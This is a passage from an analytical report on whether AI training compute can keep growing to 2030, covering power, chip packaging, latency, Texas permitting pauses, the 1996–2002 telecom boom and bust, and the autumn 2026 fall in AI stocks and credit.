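That is 5.6 gigawatts (GW), which Epoch AI rounded to 6. The calculation also works in the other direction, from the power of a site to the size of the run. For a 5 GW site in 2030:

chips = 5 GW ÷ 1,700 watts = 2.9 million

speed = 2.9 million × 8×10^15 FLOP per second × 40% utilisation = 9.4×10^21 FLOP per second

training compute = 9.4×10^21 × 2.6×10^7 seconds (300 days) = 2.4×10^29 FLOP

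The 8×10^15 is the H100's 8-bit speed multiplied by four for better efficiency. In 100 days the same site would manage only 8×10^28 FLOP.

Epoch AI thought one campus could have between 1 and 5 GW by 2030. The head of NextEra, the largest American utility, had said that sites for 1 GW existed but that 5 GW would be hard to place. A company could get more by spreading a run over many sites. US data centres had about 40 GW of capacity in 2024, and at 15% growth a year they would have 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take 60 GW and leave 30 GW for AI. Epoch AI guessed that the best-supplied company would hold 33% of this and could give 80% of its share to one run:

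30 GW × 0.33 × 0.80 ≈ 8 GW

Because all these inputs are uncertain, the range is 2 to 45 GW.

The 80% now looks much too high. According to a later paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, AI power use divides about equally between training, experiments and inference. If training's share is a third instead of 80%, the 8 GW falls to 3.3 GW. But the 30 GW looks too low, since more than 50 GW of American AI capacity is plausible by 2030, according to the same paper. With both corrections, the largest run could draw about 5.5 GW, close to what 2×10^29 FLOP requires.

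The joint paper forecasts that the largest run will need 4 to 16 GW in 2030. Power for such runs had been growing 2.2x a year, and the paper puts future growth at 2.2x to 2.9x a year. The faster rate applies if labs can no longer extend runs much and need more chips at once instead. For example, if each year compute grows 4.5x, chips become 1.4x as efficient and runs become 1.1x as long, power grows 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.1) = 2.9x. The forecast covers only demand, and according to the paper, utilities may be unable to supply the upper end.

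In its 2025 report *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI again found that growth could continue. It projected models with 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, trained on clusters that cost about $200 billion. It thought the most likely causes of a departure from the trend were investors losing confidence, governments regulating tightly, chips or power running short, and AI beginning to automate research.

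### Chips and latency

To make an AI chip, TSMC joins processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a step called advanced packaging. In 2024, packaging and memory were scarcer than processors. TSMC planned to raise its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers (discs of silicon) a month at the end of 2023 to about 35,000 a year later, then by 60% a year through 2026. Epoch AI assumed that production of AI processors would grow by 30% to 100% a year. It projected that the largest training run in 2030 could use 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, with a median of 100 million. A six-month run of 2×10^29 FLOP would need 16 million of them.

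Epoch AI also assumed that new chips would get 44% faster each year, so the total computing power of the chips produced each year would grow 1.9x to 2.9x annually. Measured growth since 2024 is about 2.5x a year. This is indirect evidence that packaging and memory output have grown within the expected range, by roughly 74% a year if chips improved as assumed.

The share of the world's AI chips that one training run can use may matter more than how many chips are produced. The 2024 study allowed a single run 26% of them. OpenAI, probably the largest user, had about 11% at the end of 2025, so a run using a third of its chips would use under 4% of the world's total. The table starts from the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and gives the largest possible six-month run in 2030.

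| Yearly growth of the world's stock | Stock at the end of 2029 (H100-equivalents) | Largest run with 26% of the stock | Largest run with 3.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5x | 780 million | 2.6×10^30 FLOP | 3.6×10^29 FLOP |
| 2.0x | 320 million | 1.0×10^30 FLOP | 1.5×10^29 FLOP |
| 1.5x | 100 million | 3.3×10^29 FLOP | 4.7×10^28 FLOP |

At the current growth rate, a training run of 2×10^29 FLOP is feasible even with the smaller share. If growth fell to 1.5x a year, a lab with that share would have to use far more of its chips for training.

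Latency is a more distant limit. A model learns from text in batches and updates its parameters after each one. Within a batch, the layers have to run one after another, and each takes at least 110 microseconds. A run of 2×10^29 FLOP with the best balance of text and parameters would use about 800 trillion tokens, or 14 million batches of 60 million tokens. Finishing in nine months would leave 1.7 seconds for each batch. That is enough time for about 15,000 layers, or about 4,000 if each takes the 400 microseconds Epoch AI estimates for very large clusters. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers. Epoch AI put the latency limit at 3×10^30 to 10^32 FLOP, at least 6,000 times the compute of Grok 4.

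### Power in late 2026

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is one of the largest AI sites. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that Oracle had delivered six of the campus's eight buildings by September, which Epoch AI converts to 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November. If they have the same capacity as the others, the campus has about 820 MW. Its capacity would have to grow 1.65x a year to reach 5 GW by mid-2030.

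If chips have become more efficient at the rate Epoch AI expected, the first six buildings, with 618 MW, could already support a training run of about 4×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. The 2024 projection implies that the largest run in late 2026 would use only about 10^27 FLOP, so power at a single site probably hasn't held back training yet.

Sims (2026), in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, reports an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that developers will delay or cancel 30 to 50% of the AI data centres planned for the United States in 2026. Sites due that year totalled at least 16 GW, but only about 5 GW was under construction, and building a site usually takes 12 to 18 months. Developers were short of power and of equipment such as transformers and batteries.

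The wait for power is a bigger obstacle than its price. In the 2024 study, a gas plant costs $900 to $2,500 per kilowatt, while the H100s that use a kilowatt cost about $17,000. But connecting new generation to the grid took an average of five years, and a new transmission line took about ten. Builders can finish a gas plant in under two years, so some developers generate their own power. Kern finds that the Texas projects now going ahead tend to have their own power supply and a customer.

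Much of the talk of a power crunch goes back to a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data-centre developers will be 34% short of power through 2028, or about 32 GW, as reported in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia, Broadcom Shielded From US Power Crunch; Memory Makers Exposed*. The estimate comes from the bank's own model of supply and demand, which already counts possible power from gas turbines, according to EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Projects 32-Gigawatt U.S. Data Center Power Gap by 2028* (2026).

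If the 32 GW shortfall is 34% of what developers need, they need about 94 GW and will get about 62 GW. The 62 GW is more than the 50 GW that the 2024 study expected all American data centres to add by 2030. The shortage is large because developers plan to build so much, and growth could still exceed what Epoch AI assumed.

Building abroad closes little of the gap. In the Tribune's *Morgan Stanley cuts US global computing share forecast to 55 pc*, the bank says that Europe has too little power and approves plans slowly, and that instability makes it difficult to build in the Middle East. The estimate already assumes that American hyperscalers will move 14 GW of demand to Asia by 2030.

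In November Morgan Stanley estimated that about 5 GW of American capacity could open in 2029, a year late (EconoTimes, *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving*, 2026). That is 8% of the 62 GW. If compute grows 2.5x a year, an 8% shortfall delays it by about a month. If nobody filled any of the 34% gap, compute would be about five months behind developers' plans.

### Pauses, votes and export controls

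The 2024 study mentioned political obstacles but did not model them. In August 2026 Texas had requests to connect 474 GW to its grid, which led Governor Greg Abbott to call for an audit (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). Peak demand on that grid has never been much over 90 GW. ERCOT, the grid operator, stopped approving connections for data centres of 75 MW or more. In September Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centres.

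The agency resumed on 16 November, but as of 28 November there was no public sign that the grid pause had ended, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT's audit reports are due on 10 December. In its first sorting of the queue, ERCOT conditionally gave top status to 66.4 GW, put 127.9 GW in a lower tier and excluded 302.2 GW from its first group study, which suggests that few of the projects are firm.

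Texas's next governor, Gina Hinojosa, takes office on 19 January and has promised to stop new approvals until the legislature passes stricter rules, which could take until May 2027. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites the research firm Modo Energy, which counts 25 GW under construction in the state, 4.6 GW with permits and 90 GW at earlier stages. If her moratorium spares projects that already have permits, about 30 GW could still go ahead in Texas alone. The 2024 study allowed the same amount for AI in the whole country in 2030, though not all of the Texas capacity will be for AI.

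Voters elsewhere also favoured restrictions on data centres, doing so in 40 of 41 cases in local ballots on 3 November, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). A consultancy cited in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) counts 44 restrictions, nearly half of them in Ohio. The votes were in individual communities and many of the measures are not bans, contrary to the title of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot All Voted to Ban* (2026). The most common type caps a site's power, typically at 25 MW, so a 5 GW training run would need 200 sites of that size.

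State law often protects projects that already have approval, and large sites take one to three years to build, so the votes will probably have little effect on compute before 2028, but they make the later part of the forecast less certain.

Totals for blocked projects need care because two organisations count different things, and one of them, the research firm Data Center Watch, includes delays. Its *Q3-Q4 2025 UPDATE* gives at least $156 billion for 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports that it counted more than $130 billion for the first quarter of 2026. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives $68 billion for the second quarter. The first two figures add up to $286 billion, so if Morgan Stanley or another bank quotes that total, it is probably repeating Data Center Watch's count.

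Heatmap Pro, a data service, counts only cancellations. It counted at least $260 billion in the first nine months of 2026, half of it in the third quarter, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Adding this total to Data Center Watch's figures would count many projects twice. Both totals include the full budgets of projects that would have taken years to build, so they cannot be subtracted from this year's capex.

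American export controls restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to China. China has plenty of power, as its providers installed over a terawatt of generating capacity in about a decade, but Huawei cannot make up for the missing chip imports. While chips are scarce, other buyers will probably take the ones that China cannot buy. The controls therefore limit the largest Chinese training run much more than the largest run in the world.

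| Limit | 2024 estimate for the largest run in 2030 | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1–5 GW, or 10^28 to 3×10^29 FLOP | About 820 MW at Abilene, if the last two buildings are running |
| Power across US sites | 2–45 GW, or 2×10^28 to 2×10^30 FLOP | 25 GW under construction in Texas; forecast national gap of 32 GW through 2028 |
| Packaging and memory | 20–400 million H100-equivalents, or 10^29 to 5×10^30 FLOP | Computing power sold grows about 2.5x a year, within the assumed range; memory prices are up |
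| Latency | 3×10^30 to 10^32 FLOP | Thousands of times beyond the largest known run |
| Approvals | Not modelled | Grid approvals paused in Texas; limits favoured in 40 of 41 local votes |
| Export controls | Not modelled; the study covers US runs | Chinese developers short of chips |

The study's data limit, 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP, left out synthetic data.

### When spending rises faster than compute

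To estimate how much compute a sum of money will buy, a forecaster has to divide it by the price of compute, which shortages push up. Sims reports that AI data centres have drawn memory production away from PCs and game consoles and made memory more expensive.

Suppose memory is a quarter of the cost of an AI server and its price doubles while other prices stay the same. The server then costs 25% more. If a company raises its spending from $100 million to $140 million, in line with the 40% growth in AI capex that UBS expects for 2027, it gets only 12% more servers:

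1.40 ÷ 1.25 = 1.12

At the old prices, those servers would have cost $112 million. So $12 million of the extra $40 million buys more hardware, and the other $28 million covers higher prices. Once better chips are included, the larger budget buys 1.7x as much new compute instead of 2.1x.

The split depends on how readily suppliers respond. If a 1% higher price brings out e% more supply, then the part of spending growth that becomes extra quantity, measured in logarithms, is:

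share going to quantity = e ÷ (1 + e)

In the example, e is about 0.5, so a third of the growth becomes hardware. Memory supply may respond even less in the first year, because factories take years to build. It may respond more later, because high prices encourage manufacturers to expand.

A power shortage could end the memory shortage. Morgan Stanley warns that customers who cannot install computers on time may delay or cancel orders, leaving memory makers with unsold stock. Memory prices would then fall, and a given budget would buy more compute. Forecasters can avoid much of the error caused by changing prices if they count chips instead of dollars, as long as they don't estimate the count by dividing revenue by an outdated price.

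### Longer lead times

In a 2025 article for Epoch AI, Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued that growth would slow even if companies could eventually build everything they wanted. Their argument starts from lead time, the time between deciding to invest in capacity and first using it, which they estimate rises with the size of the investment.

| A lab's investment in compute | What it has to wait for | Lead time |
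|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Delivery of its own chips | About six months |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | A very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new chip factory | 4–5 years |

Investors do not know what a thousandfold increase in compute would earn, so Edelman and Ho expect them to fund a smaller increase and see what the resulting products earn before deciding on the next. Longer rounds delay that evidence.

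OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in mid-2025, and Edelman and Ho estimated that it was growing 2.2x a year. At that rate it would reach $1 trillion around 2030. They think each tenfold increase adds about a year to lead times, which moves the date to around 2035.

A simple version of Edelman and Ho's model gives nearly the same answer. It assumes that investors decide on growth of 2.2x at a time, that the first round takes a year, and that each order of magnitude of growth adds a year to the length of a round. Each round adds 0.34 orders of magnitude, so the next takes 0.34 years longer, and the fifth takes almost two and a half years. Compute reaches $1 trillion in late 2034. Edelman and Ho are unsure that an order of magnitude adds a full year. They also mention eight months and say four is plausible, which would move the date to mid-2033 or early 2032, respectively.

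The argument applies to a lab's total compute. Edelman and Ho expected training runs to keep growing 5x a year for another year or two because labs could devote a larger share of that total to them.

They also discuss ways the slowdown might be smaller. Investors would not have to wait for revenue if tests could predict a new model's economic value. Companies can apply for permits before they have funding, and they can build faster, as xAI did when it finished its Colossus data centre in 122 days instead of the usual one to two years.

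A more basic objection is that long lead times don't slow growth if companies build ahead of demand. A company that needs three years to open a site can still open a larger one every year if it orders one every year. Growth slows only if the company waits for the results of one site before ordering the next. OpenAI has not slowed down. Edelman and Ho put its spending on compute at roughly $13 billion a year in mid-2025. Growth of 2.2x a year would have raised that to $29 billion by mid-2026, but OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion in 2026.

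This evidence covers only one lab over a short period, and UBS's forecast of 7% growth in AI capex in 2028 looks more like the slowdown they describe. Building ahead also depends on investors who will pay before they see results, and the fall in AI stocks and bonds in autumn 2026 has made their willingness to do so less certain.

Labs can also avoid the wait for one enormous campus by training across several smaller ones. Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses. Epoch AI calculated in 2024 that a signal needs 0.11 seconds to go twice around an 11,000 km fibre ring connecting the main American data-centre hubs. That delay allows 240 million updates in 300 days, while a run of 2×10^29 FLOP needs about 14 million. Bandwidth is a tighter constraint. With one 2024 network switch at each site, the largest run would be about 3×10^28 FLOP, but more and faster switches should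 raise the limit to at least 3×10^29 FLOP by 2030.

Splitting a run this way lets a company use power wherever it is available, but the run still needs the same number of chips. If demand outgrows the existing chip factories, labs will have to wait four to five years for new factories.

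## The telecom boom and bust of 1996 to 2002

The telecom boom of the late 1990s ended because investors stopped funding it, though shortages of power and chips can also slow an investment boom. American telecom companies had built fibre-optic networks because they believed internet traffic was growing more than tenfold a year, when it was only doubling. Between 2000 and 2002, the companies cut their capital spending by 60%. Some trends that a forecaster might have extrapolated in 2000 broke, while others hardly changed.

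### The 100-day doubling

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce claimed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, or growing 12.5x a year. It credited the estimate to UUNET, a subsidiary of the phone company WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet backbones (long-distance trunk networks). Later attempts to trace the figure led to two different sources, neither of them a published measurement. In a 2010 message to a mailing list of network operators, the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko, who worked at AT&T's research labs during the boom, traced the citation to a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which attributed the figure to UUNET's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) identifies a different citation for the figure in the same government report, a phone interview with someone at the market-research firm JD Power.

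Traffic had briefly grown that fast. In *Growth of the Internet*, Coffman and Odlyzko (2001) estimated that traffic on US backbones rose about 92-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 1996, or a doubling every 112 days. It then went back to roughly doubling each year, as it had in the early 1990s. The last column of the table shows what traffic would have been if it had kept doubling every 100 days after 1996.

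| December | Estimated traffic (terabytes a month) | At one doubling every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 16 | – |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

By the end of 2000, the extrapolation was more than a thousand times too high. OpenAI's 2018 trend, also based on a short burst of growth, was off by that much only after more than seven years.

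Simple arithmetic could have shown that internet traffic was not doubling every three months. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that six years of such doubling would have meant, by the end of 2000, about 1.5 million bits of backbone traffic per second, day and night, for each of 500 million internet users. Most of them had modems that could carry no more than 28,000 bits per second and used them for less than an hour a day.

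### Why the claim lasted

Some of the confusion came from conflating traffic with capacity. O'Dell said in May 2000 that UUNET's capacity was doubling every four months. At the end of that year he wrote that traffic was doubling annually while capacity grew eightfold. Coffman and Odlyzko had noticed a similar mismatch in *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (1998). A WorldCom executive had said that the company's internet revenue was doubling each year while the bandwidth of its links grew tenfold, although its prices had not fallen anywhere near fivefold. People who treated growth in capacity as evidence of demand were using the building boom to justify more building.

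Engineers at the large networks knew by the late 1990s that the traffic claim was false, according to a summary of operators' recollections that Odlyzko posted in 2010. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and others found the claim useful when they asked for money to expand. Genuity, a smaller backbone company, decided not to contradict it because outsiders might conclude that the company was losing market share. At the end of 2000, AT&T's internet unit was still telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year. Odlyzko persuaded its staff that traffic was only doubling each year. Many seemed disappointed, even though AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold, which meant its market share was doubling.

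Executives used claims of rapid traffic growth to argue for more building. James Crowe, head of the network company Level 3, told financial analysts in 2000 that traffic was doubling every three or four months, so the supply of fibre could not possibly meet demand within the next few years. The argument would have been sound if the growth rate had been right. Between 1996 and 2000, the capacity of the best fibre systems grew 20-fold and the length of US fibre routes more than doubled, which together could have raised total capacity about 45-fold. Doubling every 100 days would have increased traffic 25,000-fold over those four years, but traffic grew between 13- and 23-fold.

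### The money and the collapse

Listed telecom companies raised their capital spending from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to *The Boom and Bust in Information Technology Investment* (Doms, 2004), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco. Fibre routes grew from 143,000 miles in 1996 to 320,000 in 2000. The number of companies with nationwide fibre networks rose from four in 1990 to ten in 2000.

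Besides the traffic claim, the Telecommunications Act of 1996 contributed to the boom and bust. It opened local phone markets to competition, and many new companies entered them. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the boom and bust make sense only in the context of changes in regulation and technology, which made forecasts of the market highly uncertain.

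The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, an opinion article from autumn 2026, puts the carriers' investment in the late 1990s at roughly $500 billion. That fits Doms's figures, which add up to about $480 billion for 1995 to 2000 if spending grew steadily. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* gives "perhaps as much as $2 trillion", which is hard to reconcile with either. For 2001, ISE Magazine cites an estimate that 95% of the fibre was dark, meaning unused, and The Business Times similarly puts the share in use in single digits.

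The Nasdaq share index had lost almost 80% of its value by 2002, and telecom companies had cut capital spending to $49 billion. Spending by the new local phone companies fell by nearly 80% from its peak. The builders of long-distance fibre networks, whose spending had risen the most, also cut it the most. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the oceans, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002, and WorldCom followed in July. According to Sidak's *Why Did the U.S. Telecommunications Industry Collapse?*, dozens of smaller companies also failed, and Qwest, another large fibre owner, may have narrowly avoided bankruptcy.

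Estimates of the losses differ because they cover different companies. In a speech in October 2002, Michael Powell, the chairman of the US telecom regulator, said the industry had lost nearly 500,000 jobs and a reported $2 trillion of market value. Noam (2006) puts the fall in telecom shares worldwide at $4 trillion and the industry's debts at more than $1 trillion. By his account, the industry stabilised in 2004.

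### Traffic after the crash

Internet traffic kept growing through the bust. *Internet Traffic Growth* (Odlyzko, 2003) found that it was still close to doubling each year. Odlyzko's estimates of annual growth fell to 50 to 60% by about 2008.

The bust had little effect on traffic because traffic had never depended much on how fast networks were built. In 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States, but traffic from the US rose by less than a third. On the Swiss academic network's link from the United States, traffic grew a steady 88% a year between 1996 and 2001, while capacity grew 165% a year. Large increases in capacity produced at most a brief spurt in traffic. Odlyzko concluded that users take years to adopt new services, no matter how much bandwidth they have.

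Once carriers had far more fibre than they needed, traffic could grow for years without new cables. If 5% of the fibre was in use and traffic doubled each year, the rest would fill in 4.3 years. It could take much longer, because better equipment let each fibre carry more data every year. The capacity of the best systems grew almost 1.6x a year after 2000. If carriers had upgraded all their fibre at that pace, their need for fibre would have grown only 1.26x a year, and the unused fibre would have lasted 13 years.

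This surplus kept bandwidth cheap. Prices on transatlantic routes had already been falling rapidly during the boom, and carriers that left bankruptcy with less debt could undercut their rivals. The Business Times notes that the network eventually filled up, and that investors who bought bankrupt networks for cents on the dollar did very well.

### Chips in 2001

Telecom companies were large buyers of computers and network equipment, so the bust soon reached their suppliers. Doms estimates that telecom companies accounted for more than two-thirds of the fall in American business spending on information technology (IT) in 2001. Worldwide chip sales fell by about a third that year.

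Chips nevertheless kept improving. In the late 1990s manufacturers began halving the size of chip features every two years instead of every three, and they kept to that pace through 2003. The number of transistors on Intel's processors grew almost 60% a year from 1997 to early 2004, compared with 32% a year before. Manufacturers managed this partly because they kept paying for research. American IT companies raised their research spending from $47 billion in 2000 to $57 billion in 2001, and Doms estimates that they cut it by only about 4% in 2002. Noam reports that research in telecom withered, so a longer or deeper bust might have slowed chip development as well.

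Price-performance improved more slowly after 2000. Quality-adjusted computer prices fell 21% a year from 1995 to 2000 and 14% a year from then until 2003. Processor clock speeds also rose more slowly. But progress on both had been unusually fast in the late 1990s, and after 2000 it was about as fast as before the boom, or faster. The bust may therefore have had little to do with the slowdown.

### Which trends broke

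A forecaster in 2000 could have extrapolated the money invested, the capacity installed or the technical performance of the equipment.

| Trend | During the boom | After 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Money** | | |
| Telecom capital spending | +21% a year, 1995–2000 | −60% by 2002 |
| Business spending on IT | +14% a year, 1995–2000 | −17% in 2001, flat in 2002 |
| **Capacity** | | |
| IT equipment and software bought each year, adjusted for price | +24% a year, 1995–2000 | −11% in 2001, +4% in 2002, +20% in 2003 |
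| **Performance** | | |
| Capacity of the best fibre systems | +115% a year, 1996–2000 | Almost +60% a year |
| Time to halve the size of chip features | Two years | Two years, through 2003 |
| Processor clock speed | +72% a year, 1997–2000 | +34% a year, to 2003 |
| Computer prices | −21% a year, 1995–2000 | −14% a year, to 2003 |

The investment trend did not hold. A forecaster who extrapolated the boom's 21% growth would have expected telecom companies to invest $177 billion in 2002, 3.6 times what they actually spent.

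Installed capacity continued to grow, but more slowly. The fibre stayed in the ground, and companies kept adding computers. Businesses spent the same amount on IT in 2002 as in 1999 but got 30% more for it, because prices had fallen. The bust affected technical progress least, especially the shrinking of chip features.

Growth in AI training compute depends mostly on rising spending, the trend that broke in telecom. At Epoch AI's rates, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of that growth, measured in orders of magnitude, and better chips account for the rest. If chips kept improving after a bust but budgets stayed flat, training compute would grow about 1.5x a year instead of 5x.

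### Fibre lasts longer than AI chips

The Business Times considers the telecom boom a good comparison for the AI boom because both rest on very large bets about how soon demand will arrive. It argues that the AI cycle could be harder on investors because fibre stays productive for decades, while newer chips may make an AI chip uneconomic within two to five years.

Suppose that chips last only four years, that the world's stock of AI compute has been growing 2.5x a year, and that companies then stop buying chips altogether. Because most of the stock is new, only 4% of it would be gone after one year and 14% after two, but 38% would be gone after three years and all of it after four. If companies instead made a telecom-sized cut, reducing their spending on chips by 60% at once, and performance per dollar kept improving at Epoch AI's rate, the stock would still grow by about a third in the following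 year.

The chips would probably also stay in use longer in a bust. They become uneconomic mainly because better ones replace them, so if fewer companies bought new chips, the old ones would stay profitable longer. Something similar may have happened with personal computers. Doms reports circumstantial evidence that businesses replaced them sooner in the late 1990s and kept them longer after 2000, though nobody measured this well.

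A more important difference is that AI training has less spare capacity. Internet traffic could grow twentyfold on the fibre already in the ground. If the largest training run uses 2% of the world's AI compute and could use at most 10%, as in the earlier example, it can grow only fivefold without new chips, which takes 14 months at 4x a year. Ordinary use of AI is closer to internet traffic, because more people could use finished models on chips that labs had bought for training. After a bust, AI products could therefore keep spreading while the largest training runs stopped growing.

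### The size of the two booms

In August 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared the AI, telecom and housing booms as shares of US GDP, Asianet Newsable reported. He expects hyperscalers' capital spending to rise from 0.6% of GDP in 2023 to 3.1% in 2027. That increase of 2.5 percentage points is about six times the 0.4 points he gives for the telecom boom, and slightly more than the 2.2 points by which home building rose before the 2008 financial crisis. AI investment is also growing faster, at about 0.85 points a year, compared with about 0.15 for telecom and 0.5 for housing at its fastest. The 2027 figure is based on analysts' forecasts, which companies may not meet.

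Slok warns that AI investment could fall about as fast as it rose if demand disappoints, but earlier booms suggest that it could fall faster. By Doms's figures, telecom investment rose from about 0.6% of GDP in 1995 to 1.2% in 2000, then fell to 0.45% in 2002. The fall averaged about 0.37 percentage points a year, more than twice the fastest rise Slok gives for telecom. Home building fell from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3% at the end of 2008, or more than one percentage point a year, about twice as fast as it had risen.

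The telecom bust contributed to what Slok calls the mildest recession since the Second World War. A fall in AI investment of the size he considers possible would do more damage to the economy, and lower incomes would make it harder for AI companies to find paying customers.

UBS is less worried, because the biggest AI spenders have large profits from other businesses. Many companies that failed in the telecom bust had no such profits. But the regional phone companies that once belonged to AT&T had steady income from local calls, and Doms found that they too cut their capital spending substantially between 2000 and 2002.

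## The fall in AI stocks and bonds in autumn 2026

Between early October and late November 2026, investors sold AI companies' shares and bonds heavily. By 4 December, borrowing had become much more expensive for the weakest data centre builders, but the largest buyers of AI chips do not appear to have cut their spending plans. Anyone forecasting the supply of compute therefore has to look separately at share prices, credit, spending plans and the chips in operation.

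### Share prices

The S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies, and the more technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite closed at record highs on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *S&P 500, Nasdaq reach record closing highs as focus pivots to earnings* (2026). Two days later, chip shares fell 3.4% after the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was $20 billion lower than the company had signalled, according to The Business Times' *US stocks* (2026).

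A larger fall came on 30 October, after the biggest spenders published their quarterly results. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, reported that the Nasdaq lost 2.9% and the S&P 500 lost 1.8%, the worst day for both since June.

The worst week was 16 to 20 November, when the S&P 500 fell 8.6% and the Nasdaq 10.0%, based on closing levels in ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Thursday 11/19/2026* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Wall St ends sharply lower on AI selloff*. It was the Nasdaq's largest weekly loss since March 2020. Nvidia fell 13.8% on the Friday, and the S&P 500 ended the day more than 10% below its record, a drop investors call a correction. Anthropic's shares, which began trading on the Thursday, rose 17% that day, fell 9% on the Friday and briefly dropped below their offer price of $83 the following week.

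| Close on | S&P 500 | Nasdaq Composite |
|---|---|---|
| 8 October | 7,765 | 27,193 |
| 13 November | 7,562 | 25,136 |
| 20 November | 6,910 | 22,618 |
| 30 November | 7,345 | 24,479 |
| 2 December | 7,401 | 24,689 |

By 2 December the S&P 500 had regained more than half of what it had lost by 20 November. It was up 8.1% for the year, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 12/2/2026* (2026). Nvidia recovered less. On 1 December its shares were still about 34% below their October record, according to The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026).

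AI shares fell again on 4 December, after *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's revenue had not grown since the end of September. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff* reported that the memory makers Samsung and SK Hynix lost more than 6% and that futures on the Nasdaq 100 fell 2.6%. OpenAI replied that its annualised revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter.

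### The causes named at the time

Most accounts of the fall began with doubts about whether AI would earn enough to repay the investment. The *Financial Times* and *Wall Street Journal* reports on OpenAI added to those doubts, as did circular financing, in which suppliers help fund their own customers. Broadcom, for example, was reportedly arranging $50 billion of financing for OpenAI in October, and it guarantees some of the leases under which Anthropic uses Broadcom chips. Orders funded this way are weaker evidence of demand than orders customers pay for from their own revenue.

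Interest rates were also rising. Oil prices had risen during the war in Iran, which added to inflation, and in September the US Federal Reserve raised rates for the first time since July 2023. On 2 December the US government was paying 5.08% to borrow for ten years, and traders were almost certain of another rate increase at the Federal Reserve's meeting on 8 and 9 December, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026). Higher rates make distant profits worth less today, which hurts AI companies in particular.

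Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left abruptly and returned in the week of 23 November. He faced scrutiny over alleged chip smuggling and suspected Chinese espionage, and said he did not believe he had given away confidential information. In November the US government began to require licences for sales of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

The Democrats' gains in the midterm elections of 3 November also worried investors, who expected tougher regulation of AI and more obstacles to data-centre construction, according to Business Standard's *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout*.

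It is hard to say how much each cause contributed. From Monday to Thursday of the worst week, the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies, fell 4.9%, almost as much as the Nasdaq, so part of the fall had a broader cause than AI. On Friday the Nasdaq fell 5.3% while the Dow Jones index of 30 large companies fell only 1.9%, which looks much more like a reaction to AI in particular. The effect of AI is easier to isolate in the bond market.

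### Credit

A credit spread is the extra interest a borrower pays over a safe government bond, measured in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The spread leaves out the government's own rate, so a rise shows that lenders have become more worried about the borrower or want a higher return for the same risk. A Reuters analysis of 110 AI-related bonds, published by the broadcaster CNA on 2 December, compared spreads with their level three months earlier.

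| Borrower | Median rise in spread (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | 15 |
| Major cloud companies, including Oracle | 18 |
| Chipmakers | 30 |
| Black Pearl Compute, with a data centre leased to Amazon | 61 |
| Data-centre projects | 118 |
| Oracle | 178 |
| Galaxy, for a campus leased to CoreWeave | 290 |
| CoreWeave, unsecured bonds | 557 |

Lenders treated the borrowers differently depending on who would repay the debt. Black Pearl and Galaxy both own data centres, but the spread on Galaxy's bonds rose almost five times as much, probably because Galaxy's tenant is CoreWeave, a heavily indebted neocloud, while Black Pearl's is Amazon. Oracle owes far more relative to the cash it generates than the other four hyperscalers do. If interest rates had been the main cause, government yields would have risen and these spreads would have changed little.

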